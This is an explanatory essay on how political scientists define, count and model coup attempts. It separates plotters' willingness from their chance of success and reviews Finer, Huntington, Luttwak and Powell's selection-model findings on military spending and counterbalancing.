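# Disposition and Ability in Models of Coup Attempts

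## What a coup attempt is and when an actor would try one

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of executive power by people who already hold positions in the state, most often soldiers. A revolution or civil war needs a large following, whereas a few officers in command of the right units can bring down a government overnight, often without killing anyone. Ninety-four countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2010.

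Political scientists who study coups distinguish an actor's disposition from its ability. Disposition is the actor's willingness to attempt a coup, which depends on how it values success, failure and the status quo. Ability is its capacity to carry out the coup, which researchers express as the probability that an attempt succeeds. An angry lieutenant without troops may be willing but unable, while a contented chief of staff may be able but unwilling. Rulers raise soldiers' pay mainly to make them less willing to attempt a coup, and set up rival presidential guards to make an attempt less likely to succeed. The distinction also applies to the newer question of whether advanced AI would make power easier to seize, make more people want to seize it, or both.

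To estimate either one, researchers need a list of attempts, and they have disagreed a good deal about what belongs on it.

### What counts as an attempt

A coup attempt is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Many later studies use this definition, which comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They settled on it after comparing fourteen earlier studies, which differed over who could carry out a coup and by what means. In 1970 the political scientist Claude Welch had called the coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date", which Powell and Thyne thought too optimistic.

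The perpetrators must be insiders, but they can be civilians. Samuel Finer, an early theorist of military intervention, counted only members of the armed forces. Powell and Thyne also include civilian members of government, because civilians often start a coup alone and the army decides later whether to back it. A list limited to military perpetrators would leave out attempts that the army refused to back, making coups look more successful than they are. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, made such an attempt in 1962 and failed because he lacked support among the soldiers. However, in *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified who led 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 and found that civilians led only a small number of them.

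An overthrow with foreign help can still count as a coup if insiders carry it out. Iranians removed Prime Minister Mosaddeq in 1953 with support from the CIA, and Powell and Thyne count that as a coup. They leave out the fall of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979 because the Tanzanian army drove him out.

The target of a coup attempt must be the chief executive. When a handful of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food, they never challenged the prime minister, so the episode was a mutiny. Military pressure forced out Argentina's cabinet in 1959, but President Frondizi stayed in office, so this was not a coup attempt either. The act must also be illegal. A Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to step down during the mass protests of 2008, but this was lawful. The definition also excludes incumbents who seize extra powers, because they unseat nobody.

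Requiring an overt move excludes plots and rumours. The press covers these unreliably, and rulers sometimes invent them to justify repression. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot before anyone had moved against it, so nobody can know whether the officers would have. An event can count as a coup attempt even if nobody dies.

Civil wars and popular uprisings do not count as coup attempts because outsiders carry them out. During their 1981 offensive, the FMLN guerrillas of El Salvador urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government helped them. South Korean students protested and rioted against President Rhee in 1960, and he eventually resigned, but no insider had tried to take power.

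These exclusions remove many events. After merging the fourteen lists, Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 events against press reports and rejected about 810. The rejected events included 167 with no overt attempt, 153 episodes of insurgent fighting, 52 self-coups and 43 popular protests. For another 171, they found no evidence that anything had happened.

A recent case in Niger shows how hard it can be to distinguish a mutiny from a coup attempt. On the night of 28 to 29 August 2026, soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and the airport in the capital, Niamey. A junta under General Abdourahamane Tchiani has ruled the country since its own coup in 2023. The defence ministry described the attack as a mutiny, DW reported in *Niger's defense ministry says soldiers attempted mutiny* (2026). The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) notes that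 coups in the region usually target these three sites, and adds that the soldiers may have changed their aims during the fighting. Powell and Thyne have tentatively entered the attack in their data as a coup attempt. By contrast, a 2025 revolt at the Termit garrison seriously breached the chain of command but did not target the head of state. Soldiers there rose over living conditions and short supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate, as the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recounts in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

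An attempt succeeds, under their rule, if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The current version of the data also counts power held by the perpetrators' agents. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed because they displaced Gorbachev for only three days. The soldiers who announced on state television in Benin on 7 December 2025 that they had taken control also failed, because the government was back in control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (2025).

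Powell and Thyne concede that their seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a coder can check it. Rosemary O'Kane had proposed a better-grounded test, whether the conspirators install a government of their own choosing, but to apply it a coder would have to know what the conspirators wanted. For example, after the 2005 coup in Mauritania, its leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing. A coder would have to decide whether they had failed to install their government or had planned this outcome.

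### How many there have been

By these rules, Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Africa had 169, the Americas 145, and Europe 12. Using a later release of the same data, Zhu Qi counted 491 attempts in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. Noon Post, a news site, gives 492, with 220 in Africa. Both later totals are provisional, because when Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt, they also announced larger updates that would bring "substantial revisions".

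Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. Noon Post, using Powell and Thyne's data, reports an average of about one successful coup a year in the decade before 2021. Five succeeded in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. By December 2025, allAfrica counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020.

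Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d'état continues to surge*, also count eleven African coups, in nine states. But they say the incumbent staged the one in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025 to avoid losing an election. If they are right, that event does not meet Powell and Thyne's definition.

Naunihal Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, disputes that coups are making a comeback and worries more that norms against them are eroding. Whether there is a comeback depends largely on the baseline, because coups have been more frequent since 2020 than in the 2010s but less frequent than in the 1960s.

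Other datasets give very different totals. The largest is the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 472 are realized coups, 408 are failed attempts and 281 are conspiracies that never became attempts. Even without the conspiracies, the total is 880, far more than Powell and Thyne count, partly because the dataset starts earlier and partly because its definition is wider. The Cline Center accepts rebels as initiators and includes seizures of power by incumbents. For one update, it also reviewed the events Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them. It has reclassified individual cases too, such as the events in Brazil in December 2022, which it first coded as an attempted coup and later as a conspiracy.

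Whether conspiracies count as coup attempts directly affects any estimate of ability. By the Cline Center's figures, 54% of coups succeed if conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they are counted as failures.

The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* applies a stricter definition to Powell and Thyne's cases under dictatorships, requiring that at least one perpetrator be a serving member of the military or security forces. This excludes two events often classed as successful coups, the overthrow of Bokassa in the Central African Republic in 1979 and the fall of Najibullah in Afghanistan in 1992, because the men who led them had already broken with the regime. The appendix also flags attempts that the ruler may have staged, where the only evidence comes from the ruler and opponents say it was a pretext for a purge. Powell and Thyne cite the 1994 killing of Rwanda's President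 Habyarimana as an assassination from outside the government, and so not a coup, but the appendix lists his removal as a successful coup.

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which separates coups meant to replace the leader and keep the regime from those meant to bring down the whole regime. The appendix makes the same distinction among 78 successful coups against dictators between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 reshuffled the leadership and 38 changed the regime. An officer who wants the top job in an existing junta and one who wants to abolish it are unlikely to value the status quo alike, so a single count of attempts mixes rather different dispositions.

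### The decision to try

A simple expected-value calculation shows how disposition and ability combine. Let W be the value an actor places on winning, F the value of failing, and S the value of the status quo, meaning what it can expect if it does nothing. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Trying is then worth pW + (1 − p)F on average, and the actor tries when

pW + (1 − p)F > S.

As long as winning is better than failing, this rearranges to

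p > (S − F) / (W − F).

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which the attempt is worth making. Disposition affects this threshold through W, F and S, while ability affects p, which has to exceed the threshold.

Suppose an officer values winning at 10, the status quo at 4, and failure, which might mean prison or execution, at −20. The threshold is 24/30, or 0.8. The table shows how the threshold changes when one value changes and the others stay the same.

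| Situation | W | S | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | −20 | 0.8 |
| A grievance makes the status quo worse | 10 | 1 | −20 | 0.7 |
| Milder punishment for failure | 10 | 4 | −5 | 0.6 |
| A bigger prize | 20 | 4 | −20 | 0.6 |

An officer who puts the chance of success at 0.75 does not attempt a coup in the first row but does in the other three, despite having no more troops or allies in those rows. The officer in the first row would also attempt one, without any new grievance, if p rose from 0.75 to 0.85. An observer who sees only that a coup took place cannot tell which kind of change led to it.

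The units are arbitrary, so adding 20 to all three values does not change the threshold. It depends only on where S lies between F and W. If the status quo is as good as winning, the threshold is 1 and no odds are good enough. The threshold falls to 0 when the status quo is as bad as failing, which is roughly the case for an officer who expects to be shot in a purge next week, and any chance of success is then enough.

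Rulers use coup-proofing to lower other people's disposition or ability to stage a coup, but some measures change both at once. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) treats the two as separate targets. Counterbalancing, which sets other armed forces against the regular army, should make a plot harder to coordinate and so lower p. Spending generously on the army should make soldiers less willing to intervene, but it also makes them more capable. In the example, suppose higher spending lifts S from 4 to 7, which raises the threshold to 0.9. If the same spending buys equipment that lifts p from 0.75 to 0.92, an officer who would have stayed loyal now has reason to attempt a coup.

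Zhu (2024), in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, calls coups all-or-nothing gambles that nobody stages without some assurance of success. In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu argues that plotters must be choosing carefully when to act, because attempts are rare and about half succeed. That is plausible, but the record could look the same if coups were fairly easy and few officers wanted one.

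If plotters judged their chances correctly, none would attempt a coup when their chance of success was below their own threshold, so over many attempts the success rate could not be lower than the average threshold. The actual success rate is near one half, which would put the average threshold at no more than about 0.5, well below the 0.8 of the starting example. With W at 10 and F at −20, a threshold of 0.5 requires a status quo worth −5. So either people who attempt coups are much more desperate, or less afraid of failing, than the officer in the example, or many of them overrate their chances.

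The soldiers in Niamey could fit either description. Some came from the south-west of the country, where jihadist groups had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses, so they had reason to place little value on the status quo. They may also have counted on reinforcements. According to the Egmont Institute, loyalists stopped some of these on the way to the capital, and others set out too late to help.

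## Where the distinction between disposition and ability came from

The distinction goes back to Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962), which paired an army's disposition to intervene in politics with its opportunity to do so. Finer thought the military's obedience to politicians needed explaining, because an army is better organised than any civilian body, often has more prestige, and has nearly all the weapons. Many people at the time assumed that soldiers naturally obey civilians and that coups were passing disturbances, even though 26 of the 46 states that had been independent for more than a century had seen military intervention, usually violent, since 1918.

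Part of his answer was that soldiers are poorly equipped to govern. They can keep order and build roads, but a complex economy needs civil servants and technicians whose cooperation they cannot easily compel. They also lack an accepted right to rule, and a junta that relies on force alone invites the next ambitious officer to seize power the same way.

Finer used "intervention" to mean soldiers forcing their own policies or people on the civilian authorities. This covers much more than coup attempts, including generals getting a minister dismissed by threatening to resign, or a garrison refusing an order to defend the government.

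### Motive and mood

For Finer, disposition combines a conscious motive with the will to act on it. Officers may believe that they are guardians of the national interest, or they may want to protect their class, their region, the army's privileges or their own careers. He thought they usually acted from a mixture of these motives. In 1931, for example, the Spanish army had 21,000 officers, 690 of them generals, for about 200,000 men. Promotion was slow and pay was low, so a change of government offered officers a chance to advance. Almost all of them also came from Andalusia or Castile, and they hated Catalan separatism.

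He rejected explanations based on class alone. Venezuela's armed forces intervened in favour of the party Acción Democrática in 1945, against it in 1948 and in favour of it again in 1958, and the country's ruling class could hardly have changed each time.

Finer argues that officers with a motive also need the right mood to act on it. They already see themselves as a group apart from civilians, and they may act if they also have a grievance and feel that nobody can stop them. Humiliation is especially powerful. After Egypt lost the 1948 war in Palestine, its officers blamed the royal court and the senior commanders, and in 1952 a group of them overthrew the regime. French officers similarly blamed politicians for the loss of Indochina, and their anger contributed to the revolt in Algiers that helped bring down the Fourth Republic in 1958.

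Finer admitted that the evidence on mood is thin, and after a coup it is easy to find some humiliation that might have caused it. His category of mood also includes a belief about the chances of success. An officer who feels unstoppable because he commands the only tanks in the capital may be no angrier than his colleagues, but he assigns a higher probability of success, p, in the expected-value calculation.

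### Opportunity and political culture

Finer argued that most officers make some calculation before acting on their feelings. They look for an opportunity, which arises when the government depends heavily on the army or when the army is much more popular than the politicians.

War makes governments depend on soldiers, and trouble at home can do the same. In Germany after 1918, several political movements were ready to use violence, and no government could survive them without the army. By 1923 the army's commander was effectively running the country under emergency powers. In Iraq before 1958, most politically active people hated the small ruling group but could not remove it. The soldiers who kept such a group in office could also replace it. Popularity mattered more in Pakistan in 1958, where fighting in the East Bengal parliament had ended with the death of the deputy speaker. Few people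 were willing to defend the politicians when General Ayub Khan took over.

Finer then combined disposition with opportunity. In his scheme, soldiers intervene when they have both and not when they have neither. He named no case for either combination, but his account of Iraq in 1958 fits soldiers who had both. A group of officers had been conspiring for three years when the prime minister, Nuri es-Said, ordered their troops to march through Baghdad on the way to Jordan. The officers seized the capital and killed Nuri, the king and the regent.

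Soldiers with an opportunity but no disposition to intervene usually leave the government alone. During serious riots in 1952, Iraq's regent appointed General Mahmud, the chief of the general staff, as prime minister. Mahmud restored order and resigned two months later. Finer allowed that reluctant soldiers might eventually give in to pressure from civilians, which was the official account of Ayub Khan's takeover in Pakistan. He also noted that some people there said the pressure had come from Ayub Khan himself.

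Disposition without opportunity leads to failed putsches. In March 1920 General Lüttwitz marched on Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing former civil servant, in the chancellery. The government fled, but civil servants resisted and a general strike cut off the city's light, communications and food. Kapp gave up after five days. General Sanjurjo rebelled in Spain in 1932, knowing he would fail, because he felt honour-bound to try.

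Domestic opportunities depend on what Finer called political culture, meaning the public's attachment to civilian institutions. He judged it by whether people agreed on how power should change hands and who held supreme authority, and by how well parties, unions, churches and other associations organised them. He put countries into four groups.

| Political culture | Examples in 1962 | Public response to military rule |
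|---|---|---|
| Mature | Britain, the United States, Canada | Would not accept it |
| Developed | Germany before Hitler, Japan between the wars, France | Would resist it |
| Low | Argentina, Turkey, Egypt, Pakistan | Weak and divided |
| Minimal | Haiti, Paraguay, the Congo | Too little organised opinion to matter |

Political culture also limits how far soldiers can go. They may influence a government through advice, blackmail it, displace one set of civilians in favour of another, or supplant civilian rule. Only displacement and supplantment remove the executive and can therefore amount to successful coups.

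Finer expected soldiers in developed political cultures to get no further than influence or blackmail, except in rare, brief attempts. Japanese mutineers killed several senior statesmen in February 1936 and held part of central Tokyo for four days. No senior officer or politician joined them, the emperor insisted on suppressing the revolt, and they surrendered. A rival army faction that preferred to work through existing institutions then gained power.

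Political culture is less useful for predicting coups. Finer measured it partly by whether people accepted the rules for transferring power, so a country with frequent coups will score low almost by definition. Political culture also changes too slowly to explain why an Iraqi general gave up power in 1952 and other Iraqi officers seized it in 1958.

### Professionalism, institutions and grievances

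Samuel Huntington had offered a simpler explanation in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that professional officers have specialist skills, a sense of responsibility to the state and a strong loyalty to one another. Their work absorbs them, so they leave politics to politicians. He concluded that the best way to keep soldiers out of politics is to make them more professional.

Finer objected that German and Japanese officers were highly professional and had intervened anyway. Huntington's defenders could reply that these officers were not fully professional, but then the theory would be true by definition.

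He also thought professionalism could push officers into politics. Those who see themselves as servants of the state may start judging the government by their own idea of the national interest. General MacArthur, for example, said in 1952 that it was dangerous to think soldiers owed their primary loyalty to whoever temporarily held executive power. Military specialists may also resent civilian decisions about the size and equipment of their forces. And soldiers who have trained to fight foreigners often dislike policing their own country, which was one reason for General Gürsel's coup in Turkey in 1960. In Finer's view, officers are restrained by a separate belief that civilians have the right to decide. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, also questioned how much weight Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz had put on professionalism.

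This argument was mainly about disposition. Huntington's later *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) put more weight on weak political institutions. When people enter politics faster than parties and other institutions can absorb them, each group uses whatever means it has, which for soldiers is force. This account is close to Finer's idea of opportunity. It helps explain why some countries are vulnerable to coups, but not which officers will attempt one.

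In *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973), William Thompson returned to the officers' motives and explained many coups as responses to corporate grievances, such as threats to the army's resources, autonomy or standing. Finer's cases include several such grievances. In 1954, for example, Guatemalan officers refused to arm a workers' militia for President Arbenz and then demanded his resignation.

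To learn how often grievances lead to coups, researchers need to study armies that had grievances but did nothing, as well as those that attempted coups. In *Politics and the Russian Army*, Taylor objects that much of the literature on military intervention studied coups and ignored the far more common cases where none occurred. He also points out that self-interest can explain after the fact almost any decision an officer makes, since joining a coup may bring him power and wealth but may also get him killed.

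### From opportunity to ability

Finer's account of opportunity focused on the government's weakness. In *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, Edward Luttwak looked more closely at what plotters need to do. Quinlivan (1999) quotes Luttwak's definition in *Coup-Proofing*, in which a group infiltrates a small but critical part of the state and uses it to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters must then quickly get other officials and the public to accept them. Their chances therefore depend on which parts of the state they control and how fast they can act.

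In his foreword to Luttwak's book, Finer observed that governments could use it to anticipate coups. Quinlivan thought Middle Eastern rulers had become much better at preventing them, though largely by trial and error. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded, including three in Syria in 1949. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in Syria in 1970, was still in office in 1999, and so was Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president since 1979.

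Quinlivan attributes the rulers' survival to coup-proofing. They gave sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the regime, and built armed forces parallel to the regular army. Several security agencies watched the army and one another. The rulers also encouraged technical expertise among regular soldiers and funded all these measures.

The size of a loyal group limited how far a ruler could rely on it. Alawites, the religious minority at the centre of Asad's regime, made up 12% of Syria's population. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4% of Syrians. If Alawites had the same age distribution, a security force that included every Alawite man of that age would have had only 13.7 members per 1,000 Syrians. The United States had slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while Ulster had needed as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 during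 its conflict. Quinlivan concluded that a small group could police a country if nearly all its men took part, but that a large field army had to draw on other communities too. A ruler who could not rely on the loyalty of soldiers from those communities had good reason to limit what they could do.

That can leave the country with a weaker army. Feaver described the problem as how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Powell (2012) recounts in *Coups and Conflict* that the early United States chose a weak army. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the Continental Army had shrunk to 700 men. Soon only 80 privates remained to guard military stores, with no officer above captain.

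In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a stronger army is not necessarily a greater danger to its government. Officers who seize power during a serious foreign threat must deal with that threat themselves. This makes a successful coup less valuable to them, so they may stay loyal even if they could overthrow the government.

In a 1999 review of research on civil-military relations, Feaver divided methods of civilian control into those that reduce soldiers' ability to defy civilians and those that reduce their disposition to do so. Powell applied this division to coup-proofing and tested how coup-proofing affects coup attempts and their outcomes. He also found that authoritarian leaders faced a higher risk of insurgency when extensive structural coup-proofing coincided with a high risk of a coup.

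Replacing opportunity with ability made it easier to compare plotters under the same government. A commander in the capital may have a good chance of success while a colonel at the frontier has almost none. Researchers can also count some of the things that affect those chances, such as the number of rival armed forces. The change also helps explain the timing of the 1958 coup in Iraq. The public had been intensely hostile to the government for years, but that July the government sent a group of conspirators through Baghdad with the troops they commanded.

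A measure of ability can easily leave out part of what Finer meant by opportunity. Kapp's supporters had enough troops to take Berlin, so a measure based only on military strength would have rated their ability highly. They failed because civil servants and strikers refused to cooperate. If ability means the probability of success, a measure of it has to account for this resistance.

Bad government is also hard to place on one side of the newer distinction. Finer wrote that civilian mismanagement gives soldiers "the opportunity, the motive and subsequently the pretext" for intervention. A corrupt government may make officers more willing to attempt a coup and the public less willing to resist one.

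Finer's levels of intervention also covered armies that got what they wanted without a coup. By 1939 the Japanese army effectively controlled national policy through the existing institutions, so its leaders had less reason to overthrow the government. A country may therefore have few coup attempts because its soldiers are too weak to seize power, or because they already have a good deal of it.

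## Models that estimate attempts and success separately

Many researchers who tested these ideas statistically left out failed coups. As Powell recounts in his dissertation, Londregan and Poole based their main analysis in 1990 only on successful coups, on the grounds that "there is no such thing as 'half a coup'". Alesina and colleagues used the same data in 1996 and also left out failed coups.

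The chance of a successful coup in a given year is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, so researchers cannot separate the two using only data on successes. If officers in one country attempt a coup in 10% of years and succeed in a fifth of their attempts, the country has a successful coup in 2% of years. If officers in another country try less often but prepare better, attempting a coup in 2.5% of years and succeeding four times out of five, that country also has a successful coup in 2% of years.

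Other researchers kept the failures but combined them with successes and plots in an index, the Total Military Involvement Score. It gives a country 5 points for a successful coup, 3 for a failed attempt and 1 for a plot. A score of 5 can therefore mean one successful coup, five plots, or a failed attempt and two plots. The weights are also arbitrary, and one researcher gave successes 10 points. Powell objects that plots are a separate matter, because the reasons a government uncovers a plot may differ from the reasons an attempt fails. The index measures the intensity of a country's coup activity, which is a poor guide to how likely anyone is to attempt a coup.

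### How a selection model works

A selection model uses one equation for coup attempts and another for their success. The data usually consist of country-years, such as Ghana in 1972. The attempt equation uses every country-year to estimate how likely an attempt is. The success equation uses only country-years with an attempt, because a coup that no one launched has no outcome to observe. A country-year without an attempt is therefore not counted as a failed coup.

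Powell chose a version for yes-or-no outcomes that Van de Ven and Van Praag published in 1981. It gives each country-year two scores:

attempt score = zγ + u

success score = xβ + v

Here z and x are lists of measured conditions, such as military spending and regime type. The researcher uses the data to estimate the weights γ and β, which show how much each condition matters. The terms u and v stand for all unmeasured influences. An attempt occurs if the attempt score is above zero, and it succeeds if the success score is also above zero.

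The model assumes that u and v each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve. The probability of an attempt is then Φ(zγ), where Φ(k) is the share of the bell curve below k. For example, if a country's measured conditions add up to −1.84, the probability of an attempt that year is 3.3%.

The unmeasured terms may be related, and the model estimates their correlation, ρ. Suppose the commander of the palace guard has secretly promised to help some plotters. The promise makes them more likely to try and more likely to succeed, so it pushes ρ above zero. Fear of a purge can push ρ below zero, because desperate officers will attempt coups with poor odds.

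A researcher who ignores this correlation may misjudge how easy coups are. If ρ is positive, the only people who try in a very stable country may be those with an exceptional hidden advantage. Their success rate would then overstate the chances of an ordinary officer there. Stata's *heckprobit*, the statistics package's manual entry for this model, states that a standard model gives biased results whenever ρ is not zero. A companion entry, *heckprobit postestimation*, demonstrates this bias with 5,000 artificial cases and a ρ of 0.5. The true average probability of success was about 0.60. A standard model fitted only to the cases with an observed outcome estimated it at 0.66, and the selection model estimated it at 0.61.

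The software estimates γ, β and ρ together by finding the values that make the whole record most probable. To do this, it calculates the probability of what happened in each country-year. For a year without an attempt, this is 1 − Φ(zγ). For a year with an attempt, it is the joint probability of an attempt and a success, or of an attempt and a failure, both of which depend on ρ. If ρ is zero, the result is the same as fitting two separate models.

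The attempt equation also needs at least one variable that the success equation leaves out. Without one, the researcher can separate the two processes only by relying on the assumed bell curve, and the Stata manual cautions that the coefficients then "have no structural interpretation". For coups, the variable must affect whether people try without directly affecting whether they succeed. Good candidates are scarce. For example, a harsher penalty for failed plotters could deter attempts, but it could also scare off the allies they need to win.

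### Powell's data

Powell presented his dissertation chapter as the first use of a selection model to study coups. He argued that motives alone could not explain where coups happen. Soldiers removed President Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 after he tried to abolish presidential term limits. Ecuador had loosened its limit a year earlier and Nicaragua abolished its limits soon afterwards, yet neither president faced a coup over the change.

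The chapter covers 151 states from 1962 to 2008. Powell recorded whether each country had at least one attempt in each year, using the definition and seven-day rule from his dataset with Thyne. He measured the army's contentment mainly by military spending per soldier, because there were no reliable records of pay cuts or forced retirements in countries where the army did not then attempt a coup. He also used the number of armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers.

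For obstacles to a plot, he used several measures of how far rulers had divided their forces. These included the share of all armed personnel who belonged to paramilitary units, the number of separate organisations able to fight on the ground, and an older counterbalancing index that combined the number of forces with their size. Two countries can match on one measure and differ on another. Togo and Kenya each had one ground-capable paramilitary organisation, but Togo's had 750 members and its regular army was more than ten times as large, while Kenya's was a quarter the size of the army.

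The data on divided forces were poor. They came largely from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey that in its early years covered only countries with at least 5,000 soldiers and left out many African states. The older index stopped in 1986, and three-quarters of its values were interpolated. Powell's model of counterbalancing therefore had only 1,444 country-years, compared with 5,002 in his main attempt model.

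### What spending and counterbalancing did

Higher spending per soldier went with fewer attempts in every version of the model that included it. Moving a country from the 20th to the 80th percentile of spending cut the estimated probability of an attempt from 0.033 to 0.019 a year. Moving it from the lowest to the highest value in the data cut the probability from 0.064 to 0.008, though few rulers could make such a change. Armies with more armoured vehicles also attempted fewer coups, 31% fewer at the 80th percentile than at the 20th, but this result was weaker.

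Dividing the armed forces had no statistically significant effect on coup attempts by any of the three measures, but it was associated with lower success rates. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on the counterbalancing index reduced the probability of success from 0.69 to 0.36. When the measure was the number of ground-capable organisations, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.22, and a larger paramilitary share reduced it by 31%.

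The results on success are much less certain than these large drops suggest. All three were significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard that one result in ten would meet if there were no real effect. The counterbalancing estimate also rests on just 83 country-years with an attempt. Counterbalancing may still deter plotters, even though its effect on attempts was not significant. The estimate was negative, as one would expect from deterrence, but the margin of error included both a moderate reduction and a small increase.

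If counterbalancing halves the chance of success, it should deter some attempts. In the expected-value calculation, a drop in p from 0.69 to 0.36 would deter every plotter whose threshold lies between those values. Either the model's estimates missed a real deterrent effect, or many plotters did not recognise how much their odds had worsened.

In Powell's main model, coup attempts were less likely to succeed where spending per soldier was higher, and this result met the stricter 5% standard. This ran against his concern that better funding would make soldiers more capable plotters. He suggests that well-funded soldiers have good reason to resist a coup by their colleagues. Spending is therefore hard to treat as a measure of disposition alone. A plotter's ability depends partly on what the rest of the army wants, so paying the whole army more can leave the plotter with fewer allies.

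Purges had no clear effect on attempts or success. Powell measured them by reductions in the army's size over three years and by ethnic groups' loss of political power. He had expected purges to make coups less likely by removing disloyal officers and weakening the army, but they also give the victims a grievance. In Kenya, President Moi filled the military with members of his own Kalenjin group, and in 1982 the air force, still mostly Luo and Kikuyu, attempted a coup and failed.

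Military regimes had an estimated 0.055 probability of an attempt each year, about twice the 0.027 for civilian ones. The estimate was 0.058 for regimes midway between democracy and autocracy, and 0.011 for firm democracies and firm autocracies. Recent coups strongly predicted new attempts, but income and economic growth did not when the model included military spending.

Powell illustrates his argument with Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in Zaire in 1965 and at first tried to build a professional army. In 1966 the high command forced him to dismiss his prime minister, Colonel Mulamba, and he began to fear the soldiers he was strengthening. Between 1966 and 1975 spending per soldier rose from $1,280 to $2,687. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the 90th percentile for counterbalancing, with a presidential division, a civil guard and several other forces that plotters would have had to win over or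 defeat. Mobutu ruled for more than thirty years, but he both raised spending and divided his forces, so we cannot tell from his survival which of the two protected him.

### Which model the tables report

The chapter's text describes a selection model with two probit equations, which are based on the bell curve. But the notes under the tables call the models "logistic regressions", which assume a slightly different curve and give coefficients on a different scale.

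The reported numbers fit a probit. In the main attempt model, the coefficient for military rule is 0.338. For a civilian regime with a 0.027 probability of an attempt, adding 0.338 to the score raises that probability to about 0.056 in a probit, but only to about 0.037 in a logistic regression. Powell reports 0.055, so the note under the attempt table is probably a mistake.

This check cannot show whether Powell estimated the two equations jointly. The tables give no value for ρ, so readers cannot tell whether unmeasured causes of attempts and success were related, or whether correcting for them changed the results. The tables list the same variables in both equations of the main model, but they omit the squared and cubed years since the last attempt, which Powell mentions. If he used these terms only in the attempt equation, the model depends on them to separate the two processes. The counterbalancing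 model is better in this respect, because its success equation leaves out both military rule and the years since the last attempt.

### The published article

Powell also published an article based on this research, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, with data from 1961 to 2000. According to its abstract, both spending and structural measures such as counterbalancing are "effective deterrents of coup activity". "Coup activity" could refer to attempts, successes or both. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, describes the article's findings in more detail, and several differ from the dissertation's.

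| Measure | Dissertation: attempts | Dissertation: success | Article: attempts | Article: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | Fewer | Lower | Fewer | Higher |
| Paramilitary share | No clear effect | Lower | Fewer | Lower |
| Number of ground forces | No clear effect | Lower | No effect | No effect |

Both versions find that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups and that a large paramilitary force makes success less likely. They differ on whether a large paramilitary force deters attempts, and their findings on how spending affects success are opposite. The difference in years may explain some of this. With only a few hundred attempts to study, a modest change in the sample or the variables could also change the results. Powell (2017) later cited the article among studies showing that coup-proofing can reduce the likelihood of coups. That is a fair summary of the article,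 but it omits the dissertation's conflicting findings.

### Multiplying attempts by success

The estimates are more useful combined, because a ruler cares about both how often people attempt coups and how often they succeed. A country with low spending and little counterbalancing has a 0.033 probability of an attempt and a 0.69 probability that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying them gives 0.023, or about 2.3 successful coups per 100 country-years. The table shows what happens if the ruler raises spending, adds counterbalancing or does both.

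| Per 100 country-years | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful coups | Failed coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.3 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Higher spending | 1.9 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| More counterbalancing | 3.3 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Both | 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Spending and counterbalancing reduce the probability of a successful coup by almost the same amount, to 0.013 and 0.012 respectively, so they would look equally good in a study that counted only successes. But the country that relies on counterbalancing has more than three times as many failed coups as the one that relies on spending, and failed coups can also lead to deaths, purges and reprisals.

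These figures are only an illustration, because the attempt probabilities come from the version of the model with 5,002 country-years, while the success probabilities come from the version that uses the smaller counterbalancing sample. The table also assumes that spending affects only attempts and counterbalancing affects only success. The dissertation found that spending also lowers the probability of success, which would make the second row too pessimistic.

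In the article, spending makes attempts more likely to succeed. But even if every attempt against a well-funded army succeeded, the country would have 1.9 successful coups per 100 country-years, fewer than the 2.3 at the starting point. If the effect on attempts is real, the case for spending as a way to prevent successful coups holds whichever version is right about success.

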